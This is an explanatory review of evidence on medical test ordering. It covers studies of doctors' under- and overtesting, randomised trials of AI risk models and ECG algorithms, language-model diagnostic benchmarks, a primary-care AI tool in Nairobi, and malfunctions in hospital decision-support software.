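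Arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health for patients as a whole. But among the highest-risk fifth, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts had a death rate over the next year 2.5 percentage points lower than those who arrived during the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third.

The estimate is almost too large to be plausible. By the study's widest measure, staff tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the most testing and 5.8% in the quarter with the least. Even with a gap of that size, every ten or eleven extra tests would have to prevent one death within a year, which is a lot to expect of a treatment that removes a quarter of the harm. Perhaps a triage team alert to heart trouble also helps these patients in other ways, such as by getting them to a doctor sooner. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that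 better triage in general should have helped low-risk patients too, and they saw no sign of that. Their reply does not rule out better care specifically for heart problems, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

They are also unsure how much undertesting there is. In their most cautious simulation, the number of missing tests is 16% of the number that doctors now order, while in a less cautious one it is almost 100%.

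The detailed results come from a single hospital, so the researchers checked for the same two faults in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients and found both. About 53% of the tests looked wasteful, and the missing tests came to at least 18% of the number done. But insurance claims contain no ECGs, laboratory values or arrival times, so the researchers could not repeat the natural experiment or check as carefully whether doctors had good reasons for not testing.

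### What the doctors seemed to overlook

To investigate why doctors misjudge risk, the researchers also fitted a series of models with more and more inputs. The model that best predicted test results used 224 inputs, while the one that best predicted which patients doctors would test used only 49. Doctors mostly weighted those 49 sensibly, but seemed to neglect many small clues that add up, such as old laboratory results.

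Doctors also appeared to give too much weight to textbook symptoms. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. Some of this may be sound judgement, since a doctor can ask what the pain feels like and the model had only the nurse's label. More experienced doctors ordered fewer tests and matched them to risk better, which suggests that some of the skill comes with practice.

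These results don't justify letting the model order tests by itself. It had no data from ECGs or from what doctors notice at the bedside, so it overestimated the risk of many patients whom doctors had sensibly not tested. Sending all of them for catheterization would needlessly expose some to kidney damage or a stroke. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors combine the model's estimate with their own observations.

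### Why cutting tests across the board can backfire

Health systems often assume that doctors judge risk correctly but test too readily, perhaps because they are paid for each test. The natural remedy is to reward doctors for testing less, but this cuts the least useful tests only if doctors can tell which those are.

At the hospital in the heart attack study, low-testing shifts cut useful and useless tests alike:

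| Patients | Tested on the lowest-testing quarter of shifts | Tested on the highest-testing quarter of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted risk | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Highest predicted risk | 5.8% | 32.3% |

Low-testing shifts test 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients than high-testing shifts do, but also 82% fewer of the highest-risk patients. The same pattern appears across hospitals in the Medicare data. A hospital that always tested as little as its lowest-testing shifts would spend less, but would probably miss more heart attacks.

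In one simulation by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, reallocating tests cut their number by 47% and lowered the cost per life-year from $89,714 to $59,390. But 29% of the remaining tests went to patients whom doctors do not now test. An insurer or hospital that looked only at the total would count this as a success in reducing testing, and might not notice that it depended on testing some people more.

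### Scans for blood clots in the lung

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) reached a similar conclusion about a different test, the chest CT scan that doctors use to look for pulmonary embolism. A pulmonary embolism is a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually a blood clot. It can kill within hours, but its symptoms, such as breathlessness and chest pain, have many other causes. The study examined 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009. Doctors ordered the scan in 3.8% of visits, and 6.9% of the scans found a clot.

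When few of a doctor's scans find a clot, the doctor may be scanning too many people or scanning the wrong ones. The researchers wanted to separate these two faults. To detect excessive scanning, they estimated the lowest risk of a clot at which each doctor would order a scan. A doctor who scans many patients and rarely finds a clot probably has a low threshold. To detect poor selection, they compared the recorded facts that predict a scan with those that predict a positive scan. If something in a patient's history raises the chance of a clot but not the chance of a scan, doctors are giving it too little weight.

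The researchers found both faults. They estimated that 84% of doctors set their threshold too low, so the scans they were least sure about did more harm or cost more than they were worth. Doctors also gave too little weight to known risk factors in a patient's history. They scanned Black patients less often than others despite their higher risk of a clot, and scanned too many patients who already had another illness with similar symptoms.

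Poor choice of patients mattered more than the number of scans. If no doctor scanned too readily, the number of scans would halve and the net benefit of scanning would rise by 60%. If doctors weighed patients' recorded illnesses correctly, the net benefit would more than quadruple, mainly because they would find more clots. Payment does not easily explain the pattern, since emergency doctors received no fee for ordering a scan.

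These estimates rest on stronger assumptions than those in the heart attack study. Abaluck and colleagues had to infer the risk of unscanned patients from scanned patients, using a statistical model of how doctors choose whom to scan. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that this assumes insurance records can give an accurate picture of risk without what the doctor saw. If doctors didn't order a scan because a patient looked well, some of the apparent mistakes were good decisions. Still, two teams studying different diseases with different methods both found that doctors had trouble choosing which patients to test and limiting how many they tested.

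### Repeat blood counts at Stanford

Old records can show that tests went to the wrong patients, but it takes a trial to find out whether doctors will give tests to different patients when they see a risk estimate. One of the clearest successes involved the blood count, a cheap test that hospital patients often have every day or two, even when the result barely changes. In *SmartAlert*, Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts when the next count will be stable, and the software notifies doctors that they can probably skip it.

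The team ran a randomised pilot across 9,270 admissions to two hospitals. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, compared with 1.82 without the alert, a reduction of 15%, or roughly one test fewer for every three or four alerts. Measures of patient safety did not get worse. Much of the team's effort went into work around the model, such as agreeing with clinicians what it should be allowed to do and how to read a probability at the bedside.

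Repeat blood counts are a favourable case for a risk model. Hospitals order them routinely, so the developers had results for many patients, including those who didn't need the test. Selective labels were therefore probably less of a problem than with catheterization. The advice also leads directly to an action, and a doctor who wrongly skips a count can usually order one a few hours later.

### Finding weak hearts from an ECG

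The most extensive trials are of models that read ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction, which means that the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Patients may have no symptoms, and the usual way to confirm the condition is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Scanning everybody would cost too much, but many patients have an ECG anyway.

These models can pick up patterns that specialists miss. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Abbaoui, Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which 13 cardiologists checked 150 ECGs for signs of structural heart disease. The cardiologists were right 64% of the time and the model 77%. When the cardiologists could see the model's answer, their accuracy rose to 69%. They had no medical history and could not examine the patients, so the comparison tests only how well they read ECGs.

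EAGLE, a randomised trial of 22,641 primary care patients at 45 Mayo Clinic practices in the United States, tested a model that checks ECGs for signs of low ejection fraction (Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*). Tsai and colleagues ran a similar trial at a Taiwanese hospital with 13,631 inpatients, all treated by doctors who were not heart specialists. In both trials the model assessed every patient's ECG, but only doctors in the intervention group saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose doctors saw the results with flagged patients whose doctors did not.

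| | EAGLE, with the model's result | EAGLE, without | Taiwan, with the model's result | Taiwan, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New diagnoses among all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| New diagnoses among flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Flagged patients who had an echocardiogram | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |

In both trials, doctors given the model's results found more weak hearts, and the total number of echocardiograms was about the same in each group. At the American practices, more of the scans went to flagged patients. In Taiwan, flagged patients had slightly fewer scans, but 34% of those scans showed a weak heart, against 20% in the comparison group. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the warning led doctors to consult a cardiologist, who chose patients more carefully. They thought of this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs testing in another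 trial.

The Taiwanese result has another limitation. The team originally registered a study of about 84,000 patients to look for more severe weakness over 90 days. They later switched to milder weakness over 30 days and did not update the public registry until October 2024, more than a year after they stopped recruiting. They disclosed the change and gave clinical reasons for it. Still, the extra diagnoses were mostly of moderate weakness, and the trial found no clear difference in the most severe cases.

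Deaths within 30 days were nearly the same in the Taiwanese trial with the warnings (4.3%) and without them (4.5%), although earlier diagnosis ought to help because drugs exist for weak hearts. The EAGLE trial was not designed to measure deaths or hospital stays for heart failure. Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, note that neither trial's design could show a benefit to patients. They also report that roughly half of the flagged patients received no work-up. In the Taiwanese intervention group, 310 of the 629 flagged patients had neither an echocardiogram nor a cardiology consultation.

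American hospitals already use such models, although this question has not been answered. Abbaoui and colleagues list four products for detecting weak hearts that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared and hospitals use. Three analyze ECGs alone, and one works through a stethoscope. Outsiders can check few of the published models. According to Bollmann and colleagues, one group wanted to compare 51 ECG models for detecting weak hearts but could obtain only four.

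### Trials that counted deaths and heart attacks

The RAPIDx AI trial measured what happened to patients, which is a harder test. Six emergency departments in South Australia received the software, and six others carried on as usual. The software helped doctors interpret troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Modern tests detect tiny amounts, so a raised level may come from a heart attack, but also from kidney disease, an infection or hard exercise. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), the software estimated the probability of each kind of heart damage and recommended what to do next.

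The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024) reports no improvement in outcomes among 3,029 patients with raised troponin and a suspected heart problem. Within six months, 26.0% of patients in the software group and 26.4% in the comparison group died of heart disease, had a heart attack or returned to hospital unexpectedly with heart trouble. The margin of error runs from a 14% reduction in risk to a 14% increase, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

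The software reduced the use of invasive angiograms, X-ray examinations of the heart's arteries, in patients who stood to gain little from them. These patients probably did not have the type of heart attack that comes from a ruptured plaque in an artery. In hospitals with the software, 5.2% of them had an angiogram, compared with 9.4% elsewhere. Patients who probably did have that type were more likely to receive a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in hospitals with the software (82% against 68%). Among patients sent straight home, deaths and heart attacks within 30 days were no more common with the software.

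The fall in angiograms is a greater benefit than the headline result suggests. If a model helps doctors avoid needless invasive tests, patients will at best do equally well with less risk and expense, and a trial designed to detect fewer deaths will count this as a failure. The extra statins should eventually prevent some heart attacks, but six months may be too short to see the effect.

Healio's *AI decision support tool did not improve outcomes* (2024) reports that a wider analysis of all 14,131 patients who had a troponin test found a 20% lower risk in the software group, though the difference could be due to chance. A different statistical method, which compares pairs of patients by their most serious event, did favour the software. Because the trial included only 12 hospitals and its main result showed no benefit, these findings are more a reason for another trial than evidence that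 the software helps.

One Taiwanese trial did find fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a model that estimates a hospital patient's risk of dying and alerts the doctor when it is high. In this 2024 trial of 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors could receive alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the others. Most of the difference was among patients whom the model flagged, who also received more intensive care. That care could plausibly explain how the alerts reduced deaths, though the researchers say they don't fully understand how the alerts worked. The overall difference in deaths was only just statistically significant. The trial also found a 93% lower risk of death from heart disease among flagged patients, but an effect that large is probably due in part to small numbers.

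Models may also improve patients' health by speeding up treatment. In a separate Taiwanese trial, called ARISE, a model read ECGs for the most urgent kind of heart attack. The typical time from a patient's arrival to the reopening of the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* cautions that this comparison included only 145 patients, although the whole trial was very large.

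The trials in heart care show improvements in detection and efficiency more often than improvements in health. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues reviewed 11 of them and found that reductions in deaths and similar outcomes were less common, often small, and sometimes limited to particular groups of patients. This is partly because a trial needs far more patients to detect a change in deaths than a change in diagnoses. But whether a correct estimate helps anyone also depends on several human decisions.

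### When nobody acts on the score

At Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands, the MARS-ED trial tested a model that uses age, sex and routine blood results to estimate an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) gives the results for 1,303 patients. The researchers asked doctors how worried they were, how severe the illness seemed and whether the patient's death would surprise them. They compared how well the model and each of these answers separated the patients who died from those who lived. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.84 and the doctors' answers scored between 0.73 and 0.76.

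Yet doctors changed their plans for only one of the 644 patients whose scores they saw. Forty-five patients died in each group, and admissions and time in hospital were similar. The score differed from the doctor's expectation in about half the cases, so the doctors had not already known everything it showed.

Timing may explain some of this. The doctors saw the score after they had examined the patient and drawn up a preliminary plan, so it could affect their decisions only by changing that plan. The score also didn't recommend tests or treatments. A doctor who learns that a patient is more likely to die than expected still has to work out whether another test or treatment would help, and sometimes none would. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, the trial's published plan, included changes in doctors' decisions as a central measure.

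Patients may also not take the tests a model selects them for. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues describe an English trial in which a model identified people at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and offered them diagnostic tests. Among high-risk people who took the tests, 9.4% had this or a related condition, compared with 4.9% of high-risk people under usual care. But many did not take the tests, and among everyone eligible for the offer the figure was 5.6%, which is not clearly different from usual care. The lower figure is the fairer measure of what the model achieved, because people who take the tests may differ from those who don't.

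Messages to clinicians seem to work better when they point to a specific treatment. In an American trial from the same review, software searched old chest scans for calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of disease, and the researchers notified clinicians about the patients it found. About 51% of those patients then received a statin, compared with 7% under usual care, and 15% had further tests for heart disease, compared with 2%. The software identified patients who probably needed a familiar drug, rather than advising clinicians on how to balance many competing risks.

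Obermeyer has since argued for judging medical AI mainly by how well it predicts. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2025), his testimony to Congress, he asked the Food and Drug Administration to replace slow reviews with transparent tests of accuracy on new patients. He co-founded a company that supplies data for such tests, so he has an interest in the matter. He argues that long reviews keep useful tools from patients, but accepts in a footnote that only a randomised trial can show the effect on health. The Maastricht score, for example, would have done well in a test of accuracy alone.

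*Coronary Computed Tomographic Angiography to Optimize the Diagnostic Yield of Invasive Angiography* describes a trial in Ontario that builds the risk estimate into the referral process, so that its use no longer depends on a busy doctor noticing it. When doctors refer patients for a non-urgent invasive angiogram, a central office will use a model to help identify those at low risk, who can have a CT scan of the heart's arteries instead. The researchers will measure how many of the remaining invasive tests find no serious narrowing.

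## Can language models decide which tests to order?

The risk models in the heart and lung studies each estimate one outcome, but a doctor with a breathless patient has to choose among hundreds of possible tests, and the best choice depends on earlier results. Language models could in principle handle the whole work-up. They have become very good at naming the disease in difficult written cases. There is much less evidence that they order the right tests, and a large randomised trial in Kenyan clinics found no clear benefit to patients' health.

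### Choosing the next test, step by step

At each point in a work-up, the doctor can ask the patient a question, order a test, or stop and settle on a diagnosis. Each answer or test result changes how likely the possible diseases are, and therefore how useful the remaining tests would be. Researchers call this process sequential diagnosis.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection*, describe a method called ACTMED that makes each choice explicit. It deals with one disease at a time:

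1. A language model reads what the clinician knows about the patient and estimates the probability of the disease.
2. For each test not yet done, the model generates several plausible results for this patient.
3. The model estimates the probability of disease again, as if each made-up result were real.
4. A formula scores each test by how far its results would shift the probability on average, then divides that score by a measure of the test's cost.
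5. The clinician reviews the suggestion, does the test and enters the real result, and the process starts again.

If a result would move the probability of disease from p to q, the size of the shift is

shift = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and the model generates ten possible results for each of two tests. With test A, two of the results would raise the probability to 60% (a shift of 0.382) and eight would lower it to 10% (a shift of 0.037), so the average shift is about 0.106. With test B, half the results would raise the probability to 25% and half would lower it to 15%, so the average shift is 0.008. If the tests cost the same, ACTMED picks test A.

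For a typical patient in a set of hepatitis C records, the test for AST, a liver enzyme, scored 0.316 and the next-best test scored 0.191. Once the AST result was in, no remaining test scored above 0.028. ACTMED stops when no test is likely to shift the estimated probability of disease enough. How large a shift is enough depends on how far the estimate is from 50%, the point at which ACTMED switches its answer from "no disease" to "disease".

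In the threshold model, 50% is the right dividing line only if treating a healthy person does as much harm as failing to treat an ill one. In the earlier example, where missing the disease was ten times worse, the line was at 9.1%. A test that might raise a patient's estimated risk from 3% to 15% would then be worth considering, but a system built around 50% could stop before ordering it. Cost also has little influence because the formula uses its logarithm, so a $10,000 procedure counts as only twice as costly as a $100 one. The experiments gave every test the same cost, so they don't show how well the method balances cost against information.

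The researchers tried ACTMED with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on the records of about 1,000 patients, allowing up to three tests per patient. For hepatitis and diabetes, it was more accurate than letting the same model choose tests directly. Without the formula, the model tended to pick the same generally useful tests for everyone. At the strictest stopping setting, ACTMED used an average of 1.0 to 2.3 tests per patient, depending on the disease and the model. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of its decisions reasonable.

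### Microsoft's benchmark

Real work-ups involve many possible diseases at once. To test language models on this kind of problem, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025).

A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case provides a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another model scores the final diagnosis using a guide written by doctors. Each round of questions costs $300, the price of a doctor's visit, and test prices come from an American health system's list.

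Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, the second picks tests that would distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. In some versions, the panel also gets a running total of test costs and can cancel tests.

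| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One case shows where the savings came from. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain MRI and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel included poisons available in a hospital among the possible causes and asked the patient about hand sanitizer. It then confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

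The comparison with doctors is less fair than it looks in the table. The physicians were all generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines, reference works or language models. In practice a family doctor would look things up or refer such a patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues reply that the cases are online, so a search could have turned up the answer. They also ask whether a system with such broad knowledge should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The doctors attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the AI systems' results on all 304. The systems did at least as well on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't explain the results.

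Players often ordered tests that the real patients never had. The model with the case file then made up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would have hinted that the player was on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of its responses, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But the accuracy of the model's information about a disease limits how realistic its invented results can be.

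The benchmark's lack of healthy patients is a harder criticism to answer. Everyone in it has an illness unusual enough to publish, whereas most people who see a family doctor with a cough or a headache have nothing serious. When few patients are ill, most positive results can be false alarms, as in the example of the 2% pre-test probability. A system that keeps searching until it finds a rare disease would score well on the benchmark but could do a lot of harm in an ordinary clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and do not know whether the gains extend to everyday conditions.

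### Ordering scans from real admission notes

In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-3.5 notes from real emergency patients and asked it directly which scan each patient needed. Its answers often departed from the American College of Radiology's criteria. The researchers then gave the model the easier task of matching each patient to one of the 224 topics in those criteria, such as "chronic cough", and an ordinary program looked up the recommended scans for that topic. This improved accuracy greatly on every set of cases.

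The method removes one weakness of the older ordering software, which made doctors pick a reason from a fixed list, but it can't fill gaps in the criteria. The researchers had to drop 719 of their 2,513 cases because the criteria offered no guidance on them.

They then compared two models' choices of scan with the scans doctors had ordered in 117 cases at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Two radiologists and two medical students decided which scans were right.

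| | Doctors | Claude Sonnet-3.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the scans ordered | 39.3% | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| Cases with a needless scan | 7.8% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Cases with a missed scan | 6.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Average scans per case | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

Claude ordered about 30% more scans per case than the doctors, although its rate of needless scans looks slightly lower. The study counted a scan as needless only when the patient should have had no scan at all, so that rate leaves out second or third scans for patients who needed one. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the guideline, but the doctors had examined these patients and may have had good reasons to depart from it.

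The lookup step also discards the pre-test probability. For a suspected clot in the lung, the criteria recommend no scan if the risk is low or intermediate and a blood test called D-dimer is negative. Yao and colleagues needed a single answer for each topic, so they assumed that every patient with a suspected clot was at high risk. If used as it stands, the system would recommend scans for patients who would not get one under the full guideline, and doctors already order this scan too readily.

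In a separate experiment, 23 medical students and seven junior doctors chose scans for 50 simulated patients at one a minute. They were right 15.8% of the time without the model's suggestions and 25.0% with them, with no clear change in needless or missed scans.

### The right diagnosis and the right tests

The best-known study of real emergency patients measured diagnosis. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians the records of randomly selected patients from Beth Israel Deaconess. Each listed likely diagnoses on arrival, after the first doctor's assessment, and on admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing their source.

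*Science* published the final version, with 76 patients, in 2026. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that when patients arrived, o1 identified the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases (51 patients), against 55.3% (42) and 50.0% (38) for the physicians. In the earlier version, which had 79 patients, the gap had narrowed by admission, when o1 and the physicians had more information.

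In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objects to a press release that called these results "emergency room decisions". The model gave a second opinion on the diagnosis and did not manage anyone's care. Brodeur and colleagues themselves similarly note that emergency doctors mostly have to decide who is in danger, what to do at once and whom to admit.

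Researchers tested whether an early version of o1 could choose the next test in published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It chose the correct test in 87.5% of the cases and a helpful one in another 11%. The model received each case as a finished write-up, so doctors had already made most of the earlier choices about what to ask and what to measure.

Two newer studies scored diagnosis and testing separately. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built a system called MIRA that works inside a simulated patient record. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* explains that MIRA can order blood tests and scans, prescribe drugs and admit patients, while a second AI system plays the patient using details from the real record. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) reports how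 MIRA, using GPT-4o and an early version of o1, compared with ten physicians on 311 emergency cases. MIRA got the diagnosis right in 87.8% of cases and the physicians in 78.1%. Both did much worse at requesting the relevant procedures, where MIRA scored 53.5% and the physicians 38.3%.

The same gap appears in a more recent model. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the opening details of published cases and let it order tests over several rounds. It diagnosed 81% of one set of cases correctly, but only 47% of the tests it ordered were in the case record, and it ordered only 56% of the tests in the record. On a harder set of rare diseases, it diagnosed 82% of cases correctly, and 42% of the tests it ordered were in the record.

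Case records are an imperfect standard for judging which tests a model should order. The original doctors may have ordered needless tests, or may have reached the diagnosis without a test that would also have been sensible. Still, a model can guess the right disease from partial evidence without ordering the tests a doctor would need to confirm it before starting a dangerous treatment.

Better training may narrow the gap. Hsu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on 32,681 examples of simulated work-ups. After training, the model ordered 58% of the tests in the record, up from 36%, and its diagnostic accuracy rose from 51% to 74%.

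### Do language models order too many tests?

Researchers reported in 2024 that early versions of ChatGPT recommended too many tests and hospital admissions for emergency patients. Later models have also tended to order more tests than doctors do unless something restrains them. On Microsoft's benchmark, o3 spent 2.6 times as much per case as the physicians, and Claude Sonnet-3.5 ordered extra scans for the Boston patients.

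Some of o3's extra spending was useful. Nori and colleagues found that weaker models spent less because they never considered the right disease, and so never ordered the test that would have revealed it. But adding the panel and a budget cut o3's costs by about 70% with no loss of accuracy. How much testing a model orders therefore depends heavily on how developers set it up, and a hospital could ask for a version that orders less.

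Language models can also send too few people for tests. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases presented in 16 ways. The service recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but in 52% of responses to emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. In some cases describing a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised the patient to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. Patients who followed such advice might not have a test in time, like NHS 111 callers wrongly told to stay at home.

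### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model during ordinary visits. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o at several points in the visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red warning interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before carrying on, as with the soft stops in hospital ordering software.

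*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits after Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Errors in ordering tests, which included both needless and missing tests, fell the least, by 10%, or about one fewer error for every 28 visits.

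OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyze it. The graders also saw only the written notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a later trial designed mainly to measure patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After they adjusted for this and for differences between officers, the odds of failure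 were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though a modest one is possible.

Experts again rated the diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. The trial's few results on testing showed no clear change. Of the patients whom officers identified as at risk of diabetes, only 5.1% in the AI group had a diabetes test, compared with 5.8% in the other group. Among the few patients who received malaria drugs, 26 of 30 in the AI group had a malaria test, compared with 23 of 29 in the other group.

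The effect may have been weak partly because officers often did not take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 19.5% in full and another 57.3% in part. Penda's clinics also already had strong quality checks, which left less to improve. GPT-4o was an old model by the time the results appeared. A newer one might give better advice, but officers would still have to act on it.

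A 14-day follow-up can also miss benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which AI Consult prompted a clinical officer named Njeri to examine an infant's heart. She heard a murmur and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. Such cases are too rare to show up in a trial of this size. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

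## How do these systems fail, and which patients are harmed?

In most of the trials described so far, the software worked as its makers intended and researchers monitored it. In everyday use, software can break without anyone noticing. It can also work as designed and still pick out the wrong patients, because its makers fitted it to unsuitable data or chose the wrong outcome for it to predict.

### The thyroid prompt that went quiet

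Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often disturbs the thyroid gland. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year, so a rule in its record software reminded doctors to order one if a patient had been on the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

In November 2009 the software's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which still looked for 40. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) explains why the fault was hard to notice. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still saw the prompt. New patients had the new code, but their prompt was not due until they had taken the drug for a year. After that first year, the number of prompts fell slowly as existing patients stopped the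 drug and new ones started it.

The fault lasted three years and three months. Wright found it by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the software, when the prompt did not appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. By then the prompt had appeared 23,519 times, about 9,800 fewer than the researchers expected. Fewer patients than that were affected, because one patient can trigger the prompt many times.

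Wright and colleagues did not count how many patients came to harm, and doctors could still order the test without a reminder. But in *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*, about a quarter of patients who started long-term amiodarone and had at least one follow-up test developed an overactive or underactive thyroid within 18 months. *Amiodarone‐related thyroid dysfunction and associated outcomes in patients with heart failure* links thyroid trouble in heart failure patients on the drug to a 30% higher risk of death or a hospital stay for heart failure within a year. Some of that difference may be because sicker patients are more prone to thyroid trouble.

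After this discovery, the Boston team plotted the daily count of all 201 active prompts. One prompt, which reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead as Massachusetts law requires, had not worked for 850 days. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status but left the values blank, so no child could meet them. The researchers suspect that a staff member meant to edit a different rule. They estimate that about 177,000 prompts never appeared. The change log did not record the edit, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find it.

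After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy included prompts for a mammogram and a cervical smear. Doctors complained at once about the excess prompts, and the hospital fixed the problem within days. Doctors can't see a prompt that fails to appear, so faults that cause undertesting are likely to last longer than faults that cause overtesting.

Other hospitals have similar trouble. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a hospital's software, and 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only nine from routine testing. The respondents came from a mailing list, so they may not be typical.

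Some rules are wrong from the start. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes a warning that suggested heart monitoring for patients using certain antibiotic eye drops. These antibiotics can disturb the heart's rhythm when they reach the whole body, but the eye drops don't carry that risk.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, the reaction to infection that killed William Mead, can damage a patient's organs within hours, and early treatment saves lives. About half of American hospitals use record software from Epic Systems, which released a risk model in 2018 to detect sepsis. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high, so that they can examine the patient and order blood tests. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

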